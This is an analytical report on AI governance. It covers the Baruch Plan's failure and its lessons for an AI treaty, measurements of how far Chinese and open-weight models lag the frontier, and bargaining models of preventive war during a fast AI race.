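Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. According to Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's study *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Baruch declined to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He kept the proposed international authority and most of its powers, but added penalties and gave private business a larger role.

In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) prints in full, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such punishment, and Baruch wanted them to give up the veto in atomic matters. He argued that there would be little time for debate because a state that seized one of the authority's plants might, by his estimate, build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had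 prepared in secret.

The plan would have come into force roughly in this order:

1. States negotiate a treaty that sets out the authority's powers and the stages of the transition. The United States releases only the information that others need to understand the proposal.
2. The authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. The authority takes over the plants that make bomb material, and licenses and inspects less dangerous work. The United States hands over knowledge and facilities as each stage requires.
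4. Once the controls are working and the penalties are in place, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

Under the text that Baruch submitted to the commission that December, the commission itself would have decided when one stage was complete and the next could begin. A Russian version of the text appears in Gromyko (1946), *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report had already made control of raw materials the authority's first task, although Zaidi and Dafoe present the early survey of Soviet resources as a feature of Baruch's more hawkish version. The report did not say when American bomb production would stop, and it assured American readers that their country would be "in a favorable position" if the system broke down during the transition. A more tactful negotiator presenting the original report would therefore have met much the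 same Soviet objection.

### The Soviet counter-proposal and the order of steps

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch five days later with a plan that reversed the sequence. States would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months after it took effect. They would have six months to pass laws punishing violators, according to N.Z. Press Association's *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would work on ways to make states comply. The Security Council would oversee both, with the veto intact.

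When other delegates objected that this left each state to police itself, Gromyko replied that the Security Council could impose sanctions. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could not guarantee peace (N.Z. Press Association, *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*). The prospect of sanctions can't have reassured Washington, since the Soviet Union could veto any against itself.

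Under the order of steps the United States proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and atomic plants while the United States was still making bombs. If the United States had then found a reason to abandon the plan, it would have kept its arsenal and gained a list of Soviet targets. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the plan let the Americans go on making bombs through most of the transition. Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism. He wrote that the Soviets held only "two cards", American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

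The sequence the Soviet Union proposed would have exposed the United States. The Americans would have destroyed their bombs within months, with no inspectors in the Soviet Union to check whether work on a Soviet bomb had stopped. They could have rebuilt the arsenal with the factories and experienced staff they still had, but they might not have known that they needed to. Meanwhile, the Soviet army would have remained in central Europe.

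Dividing the transition into smaller steps might have reduced these risks. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs on the day inspectors entered the Soviet Union. The Acheson–Lilienthal report left room for such a bargain, but Baruch ruled it out by delaying the halt until control was fully effective. Even with smaller steps, the Soviet concession would have been harder to reverse, because the United States could rebuild its bombs but the Soviet Union could not take back what inspectors had learned about the location of its factories.

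Baruch and Gromyko spent much of their time on the veto, which probably mattered less than either thought. Wallace pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act against it, even by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had stressed the veto so heavily to the American public that he had little room to compromise on it.

### The vote and the talks that followed

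In the autumn the Soviet position softened, at least publicly. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". In November he let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, propose special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway traces these moves through Stalin's cables and doubts that either Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

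On 30 December 1946, the commission approved the report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. That morning Gromyko had again called for an early convention banning atomic weapons, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it.

Truman told Baruch that the result was a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. Soviet officials had reason to see it differently, because the same commission was supposed to judge when each stage was complete, and the Soviet Union had just found only one ally in it. Skobeltsyn had already predicted that any international control body would in reality be American.

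A history by the US Energy Department, published by OSTI, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, but the talks continued without much purpose. Early that year Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and meant to secure a monopoly, according to the United Nations record. The Soviet Union submitted further proposals in June. In November 1948 a draft directive to the Soviet delegation dismissed a plan for national quotas of atomic production as useless unless a ban came first, according to University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. Delegates in the General Assembly were still repeating the arguments of 1946 more than three years later.

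### Why it failed

The best-supported explanation for the plan's failure is that the Soviet Union was determined to have its own bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and it continued throughout the negotiations. The cables show him and Molotov discussing wording and tactics. The Wilson Center quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that he had no doubt Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. A recollection that late may be unreliable, but it fits what the Soviet government did at the time.

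Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. This claim is harder to establish, because the United States did make an offer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviets could not build their own. The condition was reasonable for a country that was demobilising its army and relied on the bomb to protect Europe, but no inspection system of the time could have met it. By mid-1946 Truman had largely lost interest, and Baruch's team preferred no agreement to one that required substantial concessions.

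This preference seemed safe to them because they expected the monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years. Scientists who gave much shorter estimates could not argue with him openly, since he controlled access to the secret information. He also kept quiet about one of the main reasons for his estimate, an American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Secrecy therefore weakened the American motive for a deal. Better information would not necessarily have helped, because a government that knew how close the Soviets were to a bomb might have considered attacking them more seriously.

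American domestic politics somewhat reduced the already poor chances of agreement, though it does not explain Stalin's conduct. In a poll of September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90 percent doubted that the country could keep it for long. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 reduced support for cooperation. The scientists who had campaigned for international control spent much of that year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme. Truman chose Baruch as a concession to Congress.

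Better leaders would still have faced the inspection problem. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and its government saw foreign inspectors as a danger to its security and perhaps to its hold on power. Any inspection system open enough to satisfy the Americans would also have shown them which sites to bomb. Political scientists call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both governments.

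For these reasons they call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each sufficient. They think success would have required a very different world, for example one in which Stalin had died in 1945, the two countries had equal nuclear and conventional forces, or Moscow had accepted a junior position. They add that they studied only one case and that the historical literature on the Soviet side is limited.

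*Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace, 1996), a Foreign Affairs article about Acheson's efforts, takes a more hopeful view, suggesting that the Cold War might have been avoided if Acheson had succeeded. But he needed Stalin's agreement, and the Soviet documents give little reason to think Stalin would have given it. The documents also show that the Soviet position on inspection could shift, which slightly supports Chace's view. The Americans never tested how far it would shift by offering an early halt to bomb production.

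Zaidi and Dafoe are more surprised that the idea got so far than that it failed. In less than a year, a proposal for an international body to own an entire industry became the official policy of the United States, the country with the most to lose from it. They credit the shock of Hiroshima, the recent experience of a terrible war and the prestige of the scientists. Support from hard-headed officials also gave the plan weight. Some of these officials wanted to please the public or expected to blame the Soviets when the talks failed, so they dropped the plan easily.

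### What came instead

No later agreement went nearly as far as the plan, which the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls revolutionary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that governments do not divert material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let the five countries that had already tested bombs keep them in return for promising to negotiate disarmament. The other members agreed never to acquire bombs and to accept IAEA inspections.

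| | Who runs the dangerous plants | What nuclear powers give up | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international authority | All bombs, in the last stage | Punishment that no veto can block |
| Gromyko's plan, 1946 | National governments | All bombs, within three months | National courts, or sanctions subject to a veto |
| IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty | National governments or companies, with inspection in states without bombs | Nothing at once | Referral to the Security Council, subject to a veto |
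| US–Soviet missile agreement, 1972 | National governments | The right to build more launchers for long-range missiles | The other side may withdraw |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is close to the system the consultants rejected in 1946. It lets governments enrich uranium and has inspectors check what they do with it. The consultants' fears proved partly right. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while a member, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built their own. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could have built them. The consultants seem to have been too pessimistic about inspection, although American and Soviet pressure on allies also helped limit the spread.

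The superpowers limited their own arsenals only after both had large ones. The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, so neither side had to admit inspectors. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, credits this monitoring with building trust for the more ambitious treaties that followed. The Soviet Union did not accept regular American inspections of its missile bases until the late 1980s. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026.

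### What would carry over to AI

Several people prominent in AI have cited the Baruch Plan as a model. Rufo Guerreschi, who runs a campaign called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, lists the researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark among them. The plan had many parts, and some would work better for AI than others.

The idea of controlling one scarce input carries over best to AI. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, so chips could play the part that uranium played in the 1946 plan. Controlling chips would be less effective, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, and a trained model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. AI would therefore be harder to control through its inputs than uranium-based weapons, but easier than weapons made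 from common materials such as clay or iron, the possibility that worried the consultants.

International ownership would be much harder to arrange, because private companies lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the technology is already in use around the world and that the barriers to entry are lower than they were for atomic energy. There is also no clean way to separate dangerous AI from useful AI, since a model that finds flaws in software can help to repair it or to attack it. The planners of 1946 wrongly hoped that a technical fix would separate the dangerous uses of atomic energy from the useful ones, and the designers of an AI treaty could make a similar mistake.

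Baruch thought the world would have up to a year's warning if a country seized a plant. But a government that seized a data centre holding a finished model might be able to use the model the same day. In that case, spreading facilities among countries, which the consultants thought would create balance, could give every host the means to break out. An AI authority would need to make seized models unusable or prevent the most dangerous ones from being built, because punishment afterwards would come too late.

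The order of steps would also be a harder problem with advanced AI. The United States could have let inspectors watch it dismantle its bombs and account for most of the material in them, but an AI developer cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. A follower that opened its laboratories first would therefore have even more reason than the Soviet Union had to doubt that the leader would give up its models in the final stage.

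Many supporters of an AI treaty believe that an offer must come before the rival acquires advanced AI. Guerreschi, for instance, calls the opportunity for a US-China agreement narrow. American officials reasoned the same way in 1946. One policy paper in the State Department's published records stated that American preeminence would wane, so the country should act before others had atomic weapons.

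The nuclear record supports this only in part. After 1949 no government seriously expected its rivals to hand over their atomic industries, so the chance to prevent a second arsenal had gone. But the United States made its 1946 offer before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and the offer failed partly for that reason. It asked the Soviet Union to stop while it was behind and to trust the United States to disarm later. The two countries reached their first agreements limiting long-range missiles once they were roughly equal. An early offer may therefore be necessary to prevent a capability from spreading, while limits on a capability that both sides have may be easier to agree on later.

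Waiting for equality might not make it safer for AI powers to accept limits. Once a country has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack, additional nuclear weapons add much less value, and this made it safer for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop bringing a strategic advantage. Two equal AI powers might each still believe that the next advance would decide the contest.

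Bohr's 1944 proposal may be a better guide to timing than Baruch's 1946 plan, because no state yet has superintelligence. If the powers agreed to limits now, neither would have to surrender a finished weapon while the other kept its secrets, which would avoid the worst of the sequencing problem. They would still need to inspect each other's data centres, and the leader would have to give up its head start. They would also be negotiating without a disaster like Hiroshima to show their publics what they were trying to prevent.

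## How fast advanced AI has spread to rivals

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. Chinese AI developers usually take less than a year to match an American model, and 2026 estimates of the gap range from about two to eight months.

### Turning test scores into months

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because it starts out too hard for most models and soon becomes too easy for the best ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows the equation

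score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit all the scores at once, which lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

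The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Researchers calculate a follower's lag by looking up when the leaders first reached the same score. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

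Most of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a second, more current measure, though it doesn't measure quite the same thing. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) converts scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis into months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) covers only cybersecurity. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

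| Who measured | Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, 2023–2025 | Epoch index | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed, January–May 2026 | Epoch index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | CAISI's suite | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the first closed model to match it | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
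| Barry | Open and closed, October 2026 | Epoch's cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, December 2026 | Benchmark scores | 93 days |

The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ almost fourfold. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, which may explain part of the difference. The estimates also have statistical error. Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 a score of 145.3, with an uncertainty range from 141.9 to 148.4. At the pace of progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, that range covers more than four months, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

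The lag seems to have shrunk a great deal in 2025 but not since. By yaroslavvb's count, open models were almost ten months behind when DeepSeek V3 appeared in December 2024, and later narrowed the gap to between two and three and a half months. But Edwards and Emberson report an average lag for early 2026 that is a month longer than the one Epoch found in October 2025. Ahmed warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

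Many news reports give the gap as a percentage instead of in months, which makes China look closer. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) puts it at 2.7 percent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent in June 2026, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reports about 3 percent in October. A percentage gap can shrink just because both countries' models are near the top of a test. It also doesn't show how long the follower would need to catch up, so the estimates in months are more useful for judging a lead.

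### How rivals catch up

Much of the catching up comes from independent research. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and CAISI judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, so the comparison probably favors its model. Even so, building a system of this size takes engineering skill that a company could not get just by copying a rival's answers.

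Published methods save followers from repeating the leaders' experiments, but the leading American companies now publish much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes, according to a Fudan University summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code.

Open weights spread a capability furthest, and other developers can build on them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three Claude models that did almost equally well in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, because later training by trial and error had improved them. A developer that starts from someone else's open model could try to make similar gains without paying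 for the first stage.

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Distillation is much cheaper than working out independently how to produce such answers, but it can begin only once the developer has access to the rival's model, so a company that relied on it would always be somewhat behind. Ahmed reports a crackdown on distillation. If distillation contributed a lot to Chinese progress, the Chinese lag should grow in 2027. Raschka's figure of 93 days doesn't show a growing lag yet, but Moonshot may have collected its training data before the crackdown.

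Stealing a model's weights could eliminate a rival's lag. There is little public evidence of such theft, and the published lags would not reflect it, because a government that had stolen a model would have little reason to let outsiders test it. A well-known early case was a leak rather than espionage. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online.

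Staff who change employers take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed, but how much they pass on is hard to measure. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI specialists to the United States has fallen by 89 percent, which leaves more of them for companies elsewhere to hire.

### What holds followers back

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. An earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) cites trade data suggesting that smugglers evaded the controls by moving $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

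A shortage of chips slows research as well as training, because developers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Under this formula, a follower with equally good researchers but a seventh of the computing power would improve its software only about 40 percent as fast as the leader. If it had to discover everything itself, it would keep falling further behind. Chinese developers have not fallen further behind, which suggests that they benefit greatly from others' discoveries.

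A rival with few chips could learn about a new method and still get little from it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that some improvements bring large gains only in very large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.

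### Whether followers need equal hardware

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

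Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Moonshot used about a fifth as many to train Kimi K2 Thinking, which it released in November 2025 and which scored 19 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer that waits a year can reach the same capability with about a sixth of the computing power, if it learns the better methods.

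As a rough calculation, suppose a follower knows the leader's methods and has a seventh of its computing power, roughly the ratio between China and the United States.

- If its hardware stays the same, sixfold efficiency gains bring it to the leader's present level in about 13 months.
- If its hardware also grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Bogaart and colleagues find that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity are growing worldwide, it needs about nine months.

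Most measured lags are shorter than nine months, perhaps because Chinese developers are concentrating their chips on training or because distillation is saving them work. The calculation is crude, because national totals include chips that serve customers. But it makes lags of less than a year unsurprising even if the export controls work fairly well.

Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but a rival with that much computing couldn't necessarily build one. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A rival would first have to learn or reinvent those methods. The strongest models may also have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov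 guessed that Claude Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods could reduce this to about 10²⁶.

A follower can reach a given level of AI capability without equal hardware, often within a year. Overtaking the leader is much harder, because the leader can use the same efficient methods with more chips.

### A model that Anthropic withheld

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored 165 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind in the same month, with 162, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 171 by late October. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160.

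Another American company therefore passed Mythos Preview within about six months, while no open-weight model had matched it by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests, so the order of models a few points apart is uncertain. It is also unclear whether withholding Mythos Preview made much difference to developers of open-weight models, since they were about as far behind GPT-5.5 as they were behind Mythos Preview.

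GLM-5.3 was dangerous even at its lower score. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, working out the flaws from patches that had not yet reached users. If the strongest cyber capability takes six months or more to spread, defenders have time to patch software, but a model well below that level can already do harm.

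Companies also have models they don't announce. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether AI could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Public benchmarks don't include such systems, so the real American lead could be longer than the published one, or shorter if Chinese developers are holding back even stronger models.

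### Equal scores and unequal power

Two countries whose models score the same may still get very different results from them. If the United States has seven times as much computing power as China, it can run several times as many copies of an equally good model. That could matter a great deal in cyber operations or weapons research, where many copies can work at once.

China may have an advantage in industry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to deploy AI, so Chinese manufacturers could use it widely and collect valuable industrial data without the most advanced chips. According to The Next Web, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, which lends the argument some support.

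A model's military usefulness also depends on the tools and people around it. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats the model, its tools, its controlling software and its freedom to act as a single system, and warns that testing models in isolation understates the danger. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government and gains from alarm about this danger, but the technical point is sound. A state with a slightly weaker model and an experienced hacking force could be more dangerous than one with a better model and no plan for using it.

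### What a six-month lag is worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubles every *T* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader's model is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower's. One measure of capability is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. If the leader's model has a time horizon of 24 hours, the follower's has a time horizon of 24/2^(*L*/*T*) hours.

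| | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | 2^(6/12) = 1.4 times | 2^(6/4) = 2.8 times |
| Follower's time horizon | 17 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Lag that gives a 1.4-fold advantage | 6 months | 2 months |

When progress is slow, the follower's model can do most of what the leader's can, but when progress is fast, the leader's model can finish a job that takes a person three working days while the follower's can only finish one that takes about a day. Current progress is closer to the fast case. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, found that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead has a time horizon 3.2 times as long as the follower's.

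The example assumes that both sides improve at the same rate and that the lag stays constant, whereas in models of a growing lead, the speed of diffusion is one of several variables. A model with three times the time horizon is also not three times as useful in a war. For some purposes only a threshold matters, such as being able to break into a particular kind of network. The follower would cross that threshold six months after the leader in both cases, but with fast progress the leader would be much further ahead by then. A government that only counted the months could see a steady lag and miss that its rival's advantage had doubled.

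## Game models of attack, racing and agreement

When AI improves quickly, a lead of a few months can change the balance of power between two states before either has adjusted. Political scientists have a standard model of how such a change can lead to war even when both governments would rather avoid it. Other researchers have modelled the AI race itself as a choice between hurrying and holding back.

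### Why governments that want peace may still fight

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If they agree on each side's odds of winning, they could divide the prize by those odds and share what the fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments do not always do this, and found essentially two reasons.

Private information is one reason rivals can fail to reach agreement. Governments know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and because they can gain by bluffing, their rivals don't believe what they say. In 1904 Russia refused to compromise with Japan because it thought Japan too weak to attack. Japanese leaders knew their chances were better than Russia thought, but explaining how they planned to win would have helped Russia stop them. A state whose secret AI model had found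 a way into a rival's networks would face much the same problem, because revealing the flaw would let the rival repair it.

The other reason is the commitment problem. A rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a bargain fails even though both sides would prefer it to war. Fearon stresses that the declining power fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no later attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have gained by promising not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise a few years later. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

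*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a prize nobody can divide does not rule out a bargain. This matters for superintelligence because two states cannot both dominate the world. If one side would win a war 60 percent of the time, the two could draw lots with the same odds and both would be better off, since they would avoid the losses from fighting. They fight because nothing would make the loser of the draw accept the result, so the obstacle is again a commitment problem.

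### A worked example

Suppose a leading power and a rising rival divide benefits worth 1 today and another 1 tomorrow. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on, and fighting reduces the leading power's payoff by 0.1. The leading power would win with probability 0.9 today but only 0.5 tomorrow, because its rival is about to acquire advanced AI.

- Attacking today is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7.
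- Peace is worth at most 1 today, if the rival concedes everything, plus 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 tomorrow, for a total of 1.4.

The leading power therefore attacks. If its chance of winning tomorrow were 0.85, peace would be worth 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and the leading power would not attack. Attack and peace are equally good for it when tomorrow's chance is 0.8.

A better deal exists in the first case. The leading power could take everything today and 0.75 tomorrow, which is worth 1.75 to it. The rival would get 0.25, and it could expect at most 0.2 from a war today. But tomorrow the rival will be able to demand 0.6, because the leading power would rather accept the remaining 0.4 than fight. Both sides can see this in advance, so the leading power can't rely on the rival's promise to take only 0.25.

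The example assumes, as Fearon does, that the rival makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand tomorrow, so the leading power gets only what a war would then be worth to it. Powell instead lets the declining side, here the leading power, make the offers, so the rival gets only its own war value. If war also lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1, peace is worth at most 1.6 to the leading power instead of 1.4, and the leading power still attacks. If its chance of winning tomorrow is 0.7, however, peace is worth 1.6 under Fearon's assumption and 1.8 under Powell's, so war occurs only under Fearon's. The declining side's bargaining power can prevent a war when the shift in strength is moderate, but not when it is very large.

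In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two sides together would lose by fighting. In the example, the value of war to the rival rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a shift of 0.3, while the two sides would lose a combined 0.2 in a war. Speed matters because a rising power can compensate its rival for a small loss of strength in each period, but one period's concessions may not make up for a sudden large loss. Powell adds that a state may choose war because deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat once. A government facing an endless and expensive AI race might reason this way.

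The declining power could be a leader whose monopoly is about to end, or a follower that expects never to catch up. In both cases an attack makes sense only if the attacker is likely to win today. Under the assumptions of the first calculation, a state with a 0.6 chance of winning today would attack only if its chance tomorrow would be below 0.2. The United States' decision not to attack while its atomic monopoly was ending is consistent with this result.

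A rising power can sometimes make itself safer by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon cites the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A state with a lead in AI could share computing power or models for the same reason. It would have to hand them over before it grew stronger, because it could later break a promise to share, as it could any other promise.

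War is also more likely when striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares such states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. No peaceful division can hold if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. If each side's costs are 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. Fearon doubts that real advantages are often large enough to rule out peace. He thinks they usually narrow the range of deals that would hold, which makes other quarrels more dangerous. AI that made surprise cyberattacks more effective could narrow that range without changing who was stronger overall.

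The bargaining model is better for identifying dangerous conditions than for forecasting wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### When the rival's progress is hidden

The worked example assumes that both sides know how fast the rival is gaining. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state can choose not to make. If the investment is fully visible, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace holds. If a state can hide its investment, it may go ahead, hoping its adversary will find out only after the balance of power has shifted. The adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

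With the numbers above, even weak evidence of a secret programme could be enough to prompt an attack. Suppose the leading power cannot tell whether its rival has such a programme and will find out only tomorrow. If there is one, the leading power's chance of winning will fall to 0.5 and peace is worth 1.4 to it. If there isn't, its chance will stay at 0.9 and peace is worth 1.8. Attacking is worth 1.7 either way, so the leading power attacks whenever it thinks a secret programme is more than 25 percent likely. A government that attacked at 30 percent would find no secret programme seven times in ten. The United States made this kind of mistake in 2003, when it invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out to be very limited.

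Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that can watch a rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly. Without a deal, the state waits until the rival seems close to success and then attacks. Both the programme's advances and their detection depend partly on chance, so the model produces rivals getting the bomb unexpectedly, crises over suspected progress and wars based on mistaken estimates. Bas and Coe find that actual disputes over nuclear programmes fit this pattern, and that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of it explain most of what happened.

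They also find that slowing a programme or monitoring it better can encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that a state that expects good warning can wait, which makes it safer for a rival to start a programme. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists sabotage and missile defence among the measures that might also backfire. Waiting for clear warning would be risky with AI, because a rival that appears to be behind could finish between two intelligence reports.

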